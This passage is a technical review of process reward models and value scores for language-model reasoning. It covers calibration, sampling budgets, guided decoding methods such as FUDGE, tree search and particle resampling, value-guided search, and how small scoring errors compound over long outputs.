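The usual remedies for miscalibration apply one correction to every score. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This works if the scores are too high in the same way on every kind of problem. But if a score of 0.9 corresponds to an actual success rate of 80% on school problems and 10% on AIME problems, no single correction can fix both.

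Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the PRM for each language model, using rollouts on 500 MATH training problems. They also replaced its single output with three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate: among prefixes that look alike to the network, only one in ten should have a lower success rate. If r is the prediction for quantile β and p̃ is the measured success rate, the loss is

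β max(0, p̃ − r) + (1 − β) max(0, r − p̃).

With β = 0.1, the loss for guessing too high is nine times the loss for guessing too low by the same amount. Raising r a little lowers the loss by 0.1 per unit for every prefix above r and raises it by 0.9 per unit for every prefix below r. These changes cancel out when 10% of the prefixes are below r.

The middle quantile was a much better forecast than the original score. With R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the squared error fell from 0.41 to 0.07 and the ECE from 0.51 to 0.07, although the calibration set had no AIME problems. The largest proportional improvement, from 0.194 to 0.003 with Llama 3.2 1B, is less impressive because that model solves 0.4% of AIME problems, so predicting zero every time would do about as well.

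### From a probability to a sampling budget

A calibrated score can tell a system how many times to try. At least one of N independent continuations succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the value of the prefix. Setting this equal to a target C and solving for N gives

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

Suppose the target is a 99% chance that at least one sample is correct, and the PRM gives a prefix a score of 0.9. The rule then gives log 0.01 / log 0.1 = 2 samples. If the prefix's true chance of success is 0.5, two samples include a correct answer only 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time, and reaching 99% takes seven. With seven samples, the system still has to recognise the correct answer among them.

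Park and colleagues used this rule to choose how many solutions to sample for each question, up to 64, and used the original PRM to pick the best one. On MATH-500, the uncalibrated PRM's scores led to a budget of about one solution per question, so accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. The budget was also the same whichever model was answering, because the PRM's only input was the question. The table shows the results with the calibrated 10% quantile.

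| Model, on MATH-500 | One attempt | Always 64 | Calibrated budget | Share of the 64 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |

On AIME, the calibrated budget was nearly always close to the full 64, so there was little room to reduce it. In beam search, where the rule applies to prefixes as well as questions, one version raised R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 82.8% to 87.4% with 37% of the usual generation. With Qwen2.5-7B, it used 58% of the usual generation, and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.6%.

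A cautious quantile is useful here because even a perfectly calibrated average can give the wrong budget. For example, a PRM might give the same score to a group of prefixes, half with a true value of 0.9 and half with 0.1. Their average value is 0.5, so the rule assigns seven samples to each. For the prefixes with a value of 0.1, all seven samples fail 48% of the time, which lowers the overall success rate to 76%. Reaching 99% overall would take 38 samples per prefix.

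The quantiles also reflect noise from the rollouts. If every prefix in a group had a true value of 0.5, eight rollouts per prefix would still give success rates spread around 0.5, with a 10% quantile of 0.25. The rule would then require 17 samples when seven are enough. More rollouts per prefix would reduce this excess.

### Predicting a whole distribution

Three methods from 2026 predict or combine a range of possible success rates. BetaPRM, the method in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ, which together describe a bell-shaped or U-shaped curve called a Beta distribution. Its spread is

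σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.5, a κ of 3 gives a spread of 0.25 and a κ of 99 gives 0.05. Training maximises the probability of the observed count, such as 11 successes in 16 rollouts. Because this probability accounts for random variation in the count, the method can in principle separate rollout noise from real uncertainty about the value, whereas quantile regression mixes the two.

The extra output helped BetaPRM select solutions. When it picked one of 16 solutions and marked down those with many uncertain steps, its average accuracy on four benchmarks with images was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than a standard PRM's, depending on the base model. An adaptive version stopped when the leading solution was reliably ahead and otherwise resampled from doubtful prefixes. It used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate.

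In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) learn the entire quantile function, so any quantile, such as the 10% or the 37%, is available without retraining. Quantiles trained separately can cross, with the 60% quantile below the 50% one, which is impossible for a real distribution. Their method prevents this with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. On a line, this keeps points in the same order, so the quantiles can't cross. To choose the number of samples, the system averages the chance of success over the whole predicted distribution, as in the calculation that led to 38 samples.

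On AIME, this cut the ECE by 52% on average, compared with 25% for quantile regression. The comparison favors the new method, because the quantile regression used a single layer on fixed internal states instead of the fine-tuning that Park and colleagues used. Even after the reduction, the ECE was between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six language models. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that calibration needs informative scores. With a different PRM, ReasonEval-7B, their method worsened the Brier score for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

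*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents BayesianPRM, which has 20 output heads that each predict a success rate. A second network learns how much weight to give each head for a given prefix. A final step then shifts the weight towards the lower predictions by multiplying each head's weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is its prediction. This step is strongly pessimistic. For example, two heads with equal weights before this step and predictions of 0.8 and 0.6 would give a combined score of about 0.604.

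Qiao and colleagues compared several methods on four image-based benchmarks, using 16 rollouts from each of 1,000 prefixes per benchmark. In the last two rows, a fifth of the training problems had labels from the same model that generated the test rollouts.

| Method | Labels from the tested policy? | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | No | 0.209 | 0.257 |
| BetaPRM | No | 0.225 | 0.286 |
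| BayesianPRM | No | 0.173 | 0.186 |
| Quantile regression | Yes | 0.167 | 0.187 |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | 0.123 | 0.126 |

BetaPRM's mean was slightly worse calibrated than the standard PRM's score, so estimating a prediction's reliability didn't make the prediction itself more accurate. BayesianPRM did best, and it improved greatly when some of its labels came from the policy under test.

### When the policy changes

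That improvement follows from what a value is. Let r be the predicted success rate, q₁ the true rate under the policy that produced the training rollouts, and q₂ the true rate under the policy now writing. Qiao and colleagues split the error into two parts:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose the PRM predicts 0.85 for a prefix from which the training policy succeeds 80% of the time and a weaker policy 30% of the time. For the weaker policy, the prediction is 0.55 too high. Better training can remove only 0.05 of that error, because the other 0.50 is the difference between the two policies. A PRM tested on familiar problems with the policy that had produced its labels had errors centred on zero. With a weaker policy, its scores were too high, even on familiar problems. The pessimistic step in BayesianPRM corrects for this only because it assumes that the new policy is weaker, so with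 a stronger policy it would move the scores in the wrong direction.

Whether a statement is correct doesn't depend on which model continues the text, so calibration for correctness may transfer better to new settings. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* fitted a two-parameter correction for a judge model on maths alone, and the correction also worked in the other domains tested, except code.

A change of policy can make the scores inaccurate without changing the ranking. If a weaker policy succeeds exactly half as often from every prefix, values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the old scores still pick the best prefix. But a rule that drops prefixes scored below 0.35 would keep all three if it used the old scores, when it should drop two. For the best prefix, the budget rule would allot three samples where ten are needed. Li and colleagues saw a similar drift as their policy trained.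 In the runs that remained stable, the frozen critic's AUC stayed flat while the best cutoff varied between 0.33 and 0.64.

Real policies rarely differ by a constant factor, though. One may be better at algebra and another at recovering from mistakes, in which case the order of the prefixes changes too. Recalibrating with a single increasing correction can't fix that, because it doesn't change the order.

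## How do partial scores steer generation?

Steering makes good texts more likely without changing the language model's weights. The usual goal is the ideal solution of RLHF, in which each finished text appears with a probability proportional to

p(text) × e^(r(text)/τ).

Here p is the unsteered language model, r is the reward, and a larger τ keeps the output closer to what the model would have written anyway.

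One way to approximate this is to generate many complete texts and pick one with probability proportional to e^(r/τ). If only one text in 10,000 is good, this takes roughly 10,000 texts. Scoring texts while they are unfinished can shift computation to the promising ones much earlier.

### The exact next-token rule

The score this requires is the *tilted value* of the prefix s, the average exponentiated reward over the unsteered model's continuations:

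T(s) = E[e^(r/τ) | s].

As in the analysis of DPO, adding up the target probabilities of all the texts that begin with s gives p(s)T(s)/Z, where Z is the same for every prefix of the prompt. Dividing the total for the longer prefix by the total for the shorter one gives the next token's probability:

P(token | s) = p(token | s) × T(s with the token added) / T(s).

A system that knew T could multiply each token's ordinary probability by the tilted value of the prefix with that token added, rescale the results to add up to 1, and sample the next token. Repeating this for every token would produce finished texts in exactly the target proportions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this rule in *Q♯* and note that it relies on the current prefix and the chosen token fully determining the next prefix.

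### Yes-or-no constraints

Suppose the text has to satisfy some condition and every text that fails is forbidden. The factor e^(r/τ) then becomes 1 for allowed texts and 0 for the others, so T(s) is the probability that the finished text will satisfy the condition. The exact rule turns into Bayes' rule:

P(token | prefix, condition) ∝ p(token | prefix) × P(condition will hold | prefix with the token added).

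In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier for the second factor by labelling every prefix of a text according to whether the whole text satisfied the condition. To save computation, their system scores only the 200 most probable next tokens.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on completing rhyming couplets, given the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to keep the metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They trained a predictor for each requirement and added the log-probabilities, which assumes that the requirements are roughly independent. GPT-2 Medium alone never met all three. A fine-tuned version met them 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%, though FUDGE's lines were less grammatical than the original model's.

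The training texts contained almost no correct couplets, but each predictor only had to learn its own requirement. In one couplet, the system needed a rhyme for "fear". It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" would be the tenth syllable.

### When the mean and the tilted value disagree

Suppose two next tokens are equally likely. After A, the text always earns 0.6. After B, it earns 1 or 0 with equal chance, so its mean value is only 0.5. With τ = 0.25, the tilted values are

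T(A) = e^2.4 = 11.0 and T(B) = ½e^4 + ½e^0 = 27.8.

The exact rule gives B a probability of 27.8/38.8 = 0.72. Exponentiating the means gives weights of e^2.4 = 11.0 for A and e^2 = 7.4 for B, so A gets a probability of 0.60.

The exact rule favours B because steering continues after this token and reaches the good ending 98% of the time. The rule's average reward is 0.87, compared with 0.75 for a system that exponentiates the means throughout. If steering stopped after this token, using the mean would give a higher average reward, 0.56 instead of 0.53.

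Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, exponentiate the mean score of the possible completions. They prove that this is optimal for an objective that weighs, at each token, the gain in value against the departure from the original model. The value assumes that the unsteered model writes the rest. They acknowledge that this token-by-token objective is narrower than one for the whole text.

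The difference can persist no matter how strong the steering is. *Q♯* gives a counterexample in which one branch always earns 0.1 and the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. As τ approaches zero, the mean rule always takes the first branch and earns 0.1, while the exact rule takes the second and earns 1.

With a 0-or-1 reward, the tilted value is

T = 1 + V(e^(1/τ) − 1),

which rises with the ordinary value V, so both rules rank the tokens in the same order. They still assign very different weights. At τ = 0.1, the exact rule weights tokens with values of 0.5 and 0.25 at 2 to 1, and the mean rule weights them at 12 to 1. For values of 0.01 and 0, the ratios are 221 to 1 and 1.1 to 1. The mean rule overreacts to differences between good options and barely distinguishes a small chance from none.

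This fits Zhou, Wang and colleagues' results on maths. The table compares accuracy and KL divergence, which measures how far steering moves the output away from the original model's, as the average log-ratio of steered to unsteered probability.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Mean rule | Exact rule | KL, mean rule | KL, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
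| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The exact rule is slightly more accurate and much less disruptive. Some of the gain could come from training, because *Q♯* also collects a second round of data in which the steered model writes the opening and the unsteered model finishes it. This lets the network learn from the kind of prefix that steering produces. The scorer had only a billion parameters, but it also raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

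### From tokens to blocks

Reweighting tokens requires a score for every candidate at every position. Mudgal and colleagues also tried blockwise selection, a coarser method. The system samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats from there. If one block covers the whole reply, the method is the same as ordinary best-of-K.

Shorter blocks make better use of the same amount of sampling. For a reply of eight blocks with K = 4, the system writes as many tokens as best-of-4, but its eight choices can lead to 4^8 = 65,536 combinations. It examines only a small part of these, and each choice depends on an imperfect forecast. In the experiments, blockwise selection needed a K up to ten times smaller to match the reward of best-of-K. It can also show the reader the first block while best-of-K is still writing complete replies.

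Blockwise selection does not sample from the target distribution, because it always takes the highest-scoring of K candidates. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most log K − (K − 1)/K per block. With K = 4, the bound is 0.64 per block, or 5.1 over eight blocks.

### Beams and trees

Unlike blockwise selection, which commits to one prefix at a time, beam search keeps several, so one bad score is less likely to ruin the answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a 2026 study of process reward models, uses beam search with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy. The search keeps four prefixes, extends each in 4, 8 or 12 ways, and keeps the four highest-scoring results. With 12 extensions per prefix, a scorer trained on both step labels and outcomes beat an outcome-trained value model by 4.9 points on two maths benchmarks. The outcome-trained model remained competitive,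 but a process reward model trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse.

Beam search can't return to a prefix that it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search can revisit branches while it is deciding on the next move, as AlphaGo did. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied it to models trained with PPO, using the critic that developers usually discard after training. For each token of the output, the search repeats four steps:

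1. Starting from the current prefix, follow the most promising branch down to a prefix that the search has not yet explored.
2. Add that prefix's most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. Score the prefix with the value model.
4. Pass the score back up the path and update the averages there.

In the first step, the search takes the token a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

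where Q is the current estimate of the token's value, c sets the amount of exploration, N(s) counts visits to the prefix and N(s, a) counts visits to the branch. A token can earn a visit because its estimate is high or because the policy considers it likely and the search has neglected it. After a fixed number of rounds, the system chooses the next token according to the visit counts.

The method needed one change to suit PPO's value models. Liu and colleagues started each unexplored branch at its parent's value, where search programs usually start it at zero. PPO's value models can output values in the tens, and if one branch has an estimate of 20 while its unexplored neighbours start at zero, the search keeps choosing that branch and hardly explores the others.

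Tree search succeeded 34 percentage points more often than sampling from the same policy when the task was to continue a negative prompt in a positive tone, and 26 points more often when the task was to continue a positive prompt in a negative tone. Using the same value model to pick the best of 50 finished continuations gave little or no improvement. For a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, tree search gained only 5 points in human evaluation.

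*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compares trees of tokens with trees of sentences. A token tree can include every likely choice, but it gets deep quickly, and the paper's token trees stopped at 64 tokens. A sentence tree is shallower but can include only the few sentences that the system samples. For GSM8K, the sentence tree allowed six sentences per branching point and a depth of eight. Expanding even a single path would therefore require generating 48 sentences to get an eight-sentence solution.

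### Resampling a population of prefixes

Beam search and tree search look for high-scoring texts. Particle methods aim to sample in the target proportions, which matters when the user wants varied or representative output. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used one to draw undesirable outputs from a language model for safety testing. Their "twist" is a learned estimate of the tilted value. The system keeps K prefixes, called particles, and works as follows:

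1. Add a token to each particle.
2. Weight each particle by its new estimated tilted value divided by its old one.
3. Draw K particles from the weighted set, with repeats allowed, so that promising prefixes multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. At the end, weight the finished texts with the actual reward in place of the estimate.

In the example with tokens A and B, 1,000 particles would first split about evenly. Resampling them with weights of 11.0 for A and 27.8 for B would then give about 284 copies of A and 716 of B, which matches the exact rule.

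The last step can correct wrong estimates. Suppose the system uses the exponentiated means, 11.0 and 7.4, and ends up with 599 copies of A and 401 of B. About half of the B texts finish well. Each good B text gets a final weight of e^4/7.4 = 7.4, each bad one gets 1/7.4 = 0.14, and each A text gets 1. Sampling by these weights gives 28% A texts, 70% good B texts and 1% bad ones, which is the correct mixture. The sample is less varied, however, because about 200 texts now supply 70% of it.

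With few particles, early mistakes can be permanent, because the final weights can't restore a good prefix once its last copy is gone. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) addresses this problem in reasoning. Its basic algorithm weights each prefix at each step by the PRM's whole score instead of the ratio of the new score to the old. If the score is a value, this counts the same information repeatedly. A prefix that stays at 0.8 while another stays at 0.4 gains a 2-to-1 advantage at every step, which compounds to 32 to 1 after five steps, when it should remain 2 to 1. Weighting by the whole score makes more sense for a PRM that scores the correctness of each step.

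These methods require very different amounts of computation. The figures below are for a 1,000-token answer, with illustrative settings and 50-token blocks for the three methods that work in blocks.

| Method | Language-model passes | Prefixes scored |
|---|---|---|
| Token reweighting, 200 candidates | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Blockwise selection, 4 candidates | 4,000 | 80 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes with 4 extensions each | 16,000 | 320 |
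| Tree search, 50 rounds per token | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Particle method, 16 particles | 16,000 | 320 |

A scorer like FaRMA's, which rates every next token at once, needs only 1,000 passes.

### Value-Guided Search

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, with many false starts and no clear division into steps. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a value model on tokens and searched over long blocks.

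The researchers began with about 50,000 maths problems with checkable answers. Four DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, together wrote 14 attempts per problem. The researchers cut each attempt at four random points, and the smallest model wrote a new ending from each cut. The varied openings expose the value model to different styles of reasoning. Because one model writes all the endings, the values refer to a single policy. After the researchers dropped problems on which all 56 endings failed, 2.5 million reasoning traces remained.

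The value model has 1.5 billion parameters. It learned to predict, at each token of the new ending, whether the attempt would turn out correct, incorrect, or incomplete (cut off by the length limit). The value is the predicted probability of "correct".

With a budget of 256 generations, the search develops 128 solutions in parallel. For each solution, it samples two candidates for the next block of 4,096 tokens, keeps the one with the higher value, and repeats this until the solution is finished. Solutions are at most 16,384 tokens long, so each requires at most four choices. The search then takes a weighted vote, in which it adds up the values of the solutions that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

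The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

| Generator and budget | One attempt | Majority vote | Weighted vote without search | Value-Guided Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 256 | 19.4% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 128 | 38.2% | 50.5% | – | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B, 64 | 49.8% | 59.6% | – | 61.0% |

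For the smallest generator, the method gains 6.0 points over majority voting. Using the value model to weight votes on finished solutions accounts for 3.5 of those points, so steering accounts for the other 2.5, or about three of the 120 problems. Wang and colleagues tested steering more directly by choosing between blocks at random and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Accuracy was lower at every budget, so the partial scores help.

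Best-of-N, which returns the single highest-scoring solution, did worse than the weighted vote at every budget. Search that ended by picking one solution also did not improve on the weighted vote. In a vote, one overestimated solution has to outweigh many others to win.

The value model was also less useful for the larger generators. The gain over majority voting was 5.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1.4 for the 14-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse with search (59.6%) than without it (67.0%). Different budgets may have contributed to the trend, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the largest model's reasoning differs too much from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. They recommend training new value models on stronger policies.

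Training on long reasoning mattered more than the scorer's size. Two PRMs with 7 billion parameters, trained on shorter solutions, did little better than majority voting when they guided the same search. The search reached 41.6% with Math-Shepherd's PRM and 40.2% with the Qwen team's.

Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked better than shorter ones, which give the value model less new evidence per choice and more chances to make a mistake. The researchers tuned the block size on AIME 2024, but this doesn't explain the overall gain, since the improvement was only one point there and at least seven on each of the other competitions.

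Part of the benefit comes from avoiding rambling. Up to half of the small generator's ordinary attempts hit the length limit, and search shortened the average answer from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens. The scores can still miss serious errors. In one HMMT problem, a block based on a misreading of the question scored 0.337, although the competing block scored 0.999 and the search chose correctly.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model adds 0.024% to the computation, but their estimate counts only one token per block. The model has to process every token in a block before it can score the end. A value model as large as the generator therefore performs about as many operations as the generator, although it reads the tokens in parallel and finishes much faster. Majority voting could have used roughly twice as many samples for the same number of operations. The comparison with weighted voting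 is fairer, because that method also runs the value model over every solution.

### Guidance on newer reasoning models

Value-guided search also works for agents. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions by searching through documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions with short answers, a single run of the model scored 57.0. Value-guided search with two branches at a time and a weighted vote scored 70.4. This also beat "parallel thinking", in which the model reads several of its own answers and writes a combined one. As in the maths experiments, the weighted vote beat both the unweighted vote and best-of-N. The 13-point gain over a single run combines the effects of search, voting and extra computation.

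In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a small probe to read the scores from the reasoning model's own internal states. Their system, Gambit, runs a fixed number of attempts at once. At regular intervals it stops the lowest-scoring attempts and starts new branches from the highest-scoring ones, so the hardware stays busy. Because early scores are noisy, an attempt must reach a minimum length before the system can branch from it. The final answer again comes from a weighted vote.

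In a pilot experiment, researchers paused 64 attempts at a hard AIME problem midway and sampled 64 continuations from the highest-scoring prefix. Of these continuations, 87.5% succeeded, compared with 6.2% of independent attempts. On another problem, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 39.1%. Both problems are selected examples. Across whole benchmarks, Gambit's largest gains over methods that only stop bad attempts were 6.7 points on HMMT 2024 and 3.3 on AIME 2025, or about two problems and one problem out of 30. The saving in computation is clearer, as Gambit used up to 68.5% fewer tokens than independent sampling.

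The choice of score matters more than the use of a beam. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested beam search that keeps the partial texts with the highest probability under the language model, without predicting whether they will succeed. On AIME and a graduate-level science test, wider beams made DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B less accurate, with a sharp drop beyond a width of two. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B did no better with wider beams, and sometimes did worse.

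Guidance has the most room to help on problems that a model solves only occasionally. A plain vote among the model's answers is enough when it almost always succeeds, and if it never succeeds, there may be no good prefix to find. DeepSeek 1.5B produced at least one correct answer in 256 attempts on 63.9% of the competition problems, but Value-Guided Search returned the correct answer on only 45.7%.

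Voting is also a reason not to concentrate too heavily on the highest-scoring prefix. Independent attempts tend to make different mistakes, but 64 continuations of one flawed argument may all reach the same wrong answer, which then wins the vote. A prefix with a slightly lower value can be worth keeping if it takes a different approach. Wang and colleagues found that running several smaller searches side by side worked at least as well as one large search at every budget, and the advantage grew with the budget.

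## What happens when small scoring errors build up over many steps?

The exact next-token rule produces the right mix of texts only if every tilted value is right, and learned values always contain some error. A 1,000-token answer applies the rule 1,000 times, so the result depends heavily on whether the errors cancel out or accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs two cases in which guidance fails badly even though every score is fairly close to the true value.

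### A slight preference for one token

Imagine a model that writes H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time. A text is correct only if it contains no c. After h letters without a c, the true value of the unfinished text is (2/3)^(H − h), because each remaining letter has a 2/3 chance of being allowed. All correct texts are equally likely, so an exact sampler chooses a and b equally often.

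Now let the learned score be too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise. The next-token rule then chooses a with probability

(1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

With ε = 0.1, the probability of an a is 52.4%, so a text of 1,000 letters has about 524 a's instead of 500. Under exact sampling, the number of a's has a standard deviation of 15.8, so the shift is 1.5 standard deviations.

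The surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, but the ordinary variation grows only with √H, so the surplus measured in standard deviations grows as ε√H. Although no score is more than 10% off, someone who sees one text can correctly guess whether the exact or the biased sampler produced it 59% of the time at 100 letters, 77% at 1,000 and 99% at 10,000.

Every text is still correct, because any prefix containing c scores 0, but the errors change how often each correct text appears. This matters to anyone who wants representative samples. With larger errors, many correct texts are almost never sampled. If the score after an a is twice what it should be, about half of all correct 1,000-letter texts, those with 500 a's or fewer, each get less than 10^−25 of their proper probability.

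### A score that arrives one token late

In the other example, each token is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the target weights each text by e raised to the number of 1s. An exact sampler generates a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The learned score of each prefix is the true tilted value of the prefix one token shorter, so both candidates for the next token get the same score. The guidance therefore has no effect, and the model generates a 1 only half the time.

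This score would do very well in most tests. It is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, and among unguided texts of 500 tokens, its logarithm has a correlation of 0.999 with the logarithm of the true value. The fault shows up only when a test compares different continuations of the same prefix.

Training can produce a similar delay. Rohatgi and colleagues used strings of bits divided into blocks of four or five bits, where the last bit of each block must be 0. The last bit is 1 if the other bits in the block contain an odd number of 1s, so the next-to-last bit already determines whether the block meets this requirement. Networks can easily learn to read the last bit but have difficulty learning odd-or-even rules, so the trained scores tended to reflect a mistake one bit after the model had made it.

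### Scores that agree with one another

A prefix's true value equals the average true value after one more token, but both learned scores break this rule. In the letter example with ε = 0.1, the average score after one more letter is 1.05 times the prefix's true value, while the prefix's own score is either equal to that value or 1.1 times it.

If a learned score V̂ does obey the rule, the steered probability of each token is p(token | s) × V̂(s with the token added)/V̂(s). Multiplying these over a whole text, with s₁, s₂ and so on as its successive prefixes, gives

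p(text) × [V̂(s₁)/V̂(prompt)] × [V̂(s₂)/V̂(s₁)] × … × [V̂(text)/V̂(last prefix)] = p(text) × V̂(text)/V̂(prompt).

All the scores between the first and last cancel, so if every score is within 10% of the truth, a text's probability is wrong by at most a factor of 1.1², or 1.21, however long the text is. But with the inconsistent scores in the letter example, a text of 1,000 a's is about 10^20 times too likely.

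Scores read from probability ratios, as in DPO, are automatically consistent because a language model's next-token probabilities add up to 1. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why such scores seem to guide token choices better than separately trained value models. A value head has no such constraint, and training it on bootstrapped targets makes it consistent only as far as the training succeeds. A score can also be consistent without being informative, as when every prefix gets the same score.

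### Deleting tokens

For inconsistent scores, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a random walk that sometimes deletes the last token. It adapts a method that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling the solutions of combinatorial problems. From a prefix s, each possible move has a weight:

- Delete the last token: V̂(s).
- Add a particular token: p(token | s) × V̂(s with the token added).

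The system picks a move with probability proportional to these weights, then repeats. In the letter example with ε = 0.1, the walk adds the letter a slightly too often. But it deletes the last letter 51.2% of the time if that letter is an a and 48.8% if it is a b, and the two biases balance.

The flows between neighboring prefixes balance for any positive scores. Suppose the walk visits each prefix s with a frequency proportional to p(s) times the total weight of the moves from s. The flow from s to a prefix s′ that is one token longer is then p(s) × p(token | s) × V̂(s′), which equals p(s′) × V̂(s′). The flow back from s′ to s is also p(s′) × V̂(s′). Since the flows match on every link, the visit frequencies stay the same.

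At a finished text, the walk's only move is deletion, with weight V̂(text). The text's long-run frequency is therefore proportional to p(text) × V̂(text), which is the target if V̂ equals the true exponentiated reward on finished texts. The prefix scores affect how long the walk spends on unfinished text and how fast it converges, but not the relative frequencies of finished texts.

The main theorem assumes that the true reward is available at the end and that every prefix score is within a constant factor of the true value. Because the walk deletes tokens about as often as it adds them, it takes on the order of H² steps to cover H tokens, or about a million for a 1,000-token text. A second theorem does not need the true reward, and it requires the prefix scores to be accurate only on average over texts from the target distribution. It guarantees only that the walk gives most good texts a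 reasonable share of probability, and its bound on the number of steps grows as H^5.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either kind of accuracy. Suppose only one of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits is correct. A model that predicts 0 for every prefix of up to 50 bits is never wrong by more than 10^−15 on those prefixes, so its squared error is tiny. But it doesn't help with the first 50 choices, so finding the correct string would take about 2^50 attempts. For steering, the ratio between the predicted and true values matters more than the difference.

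The researchers also tested VGB on a small language model trained to write balanced brackets. When given an unusual opening of 16 brackets, the model completed it correctly only 2.8% of the time. The table shows results from 3,000 completions per method. Every method except the first was guided by the same trained value model.

| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
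| No guidance | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Next-token rule | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Highest-scoring of 4 sampled tokens | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
| Highest-scoring of 8 | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Highest-scoring of 16 | 96.4% | 3 | 272 |
| Highest-scoring of 32 | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |

VGB combined high accuracy with variety but took 23 times as many steps as the next-token rule. Adding momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which saves most of those steps. But in a separate test of how well the outputs matched the target distribution, the version with momentum did no better than the next-token rule.

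That test used 12 openings and the true reward for finished strings. Plain VGB matched the target better than the next-token rule on all 12. Sampling without guidance until a completion is correct gives exactly the right distribution. This took 276 to 981 steps on average, compared with 315 to 508 for VGB, so the saving was modest at this length. The saving should grow for longer texts, because the number of steps needed for unguided sampling can rise exponentially, but none of the experiments went beyond 50 tokens. The experiments also stopped the walk at the first finished text, which the theorems don't cover.

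### Choosing the highest of many scores

In the last rows of the table, accuracy falls as the system chooses among more candidates. One possible cause is that the highest-scoring candidate tends to be one whose score is much too high, and this overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates. FaRMA's maximum over the vocabulary has the same problem.

This doesn't always make the choice worse, since better candidates may still tend to score higher. It does harm when a few bad candidates get very high scores. Say that 10% of candidates are good and score 0.9. Most bad ones score 0.3, but one in a hundred contains a mistake that the scorer misses, and scores 0.95. The highest scorer is then good with these probabilities:

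| Candidates compared | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is good | 10% | 53% | 72% | 56% | 10% |

As the pool of candidates grows, the quality of the chosen one first rises, because the pool is more likely to contain a good candidate, and then falls, because it is more likely to contain a bad one that the scorer rates too highly. Researchers call this over-optimization. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used a verifier to rank hundreds of finished solutions.

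Search over prefixes selects which ones to keep at every step. Once a beam search has dropped its last good prefix, it can't go back. If it has a 97% chance of keeping at least one good prefix at each cut, and the cuts are independent, it still has one after 20 cuts only 54% of the time.

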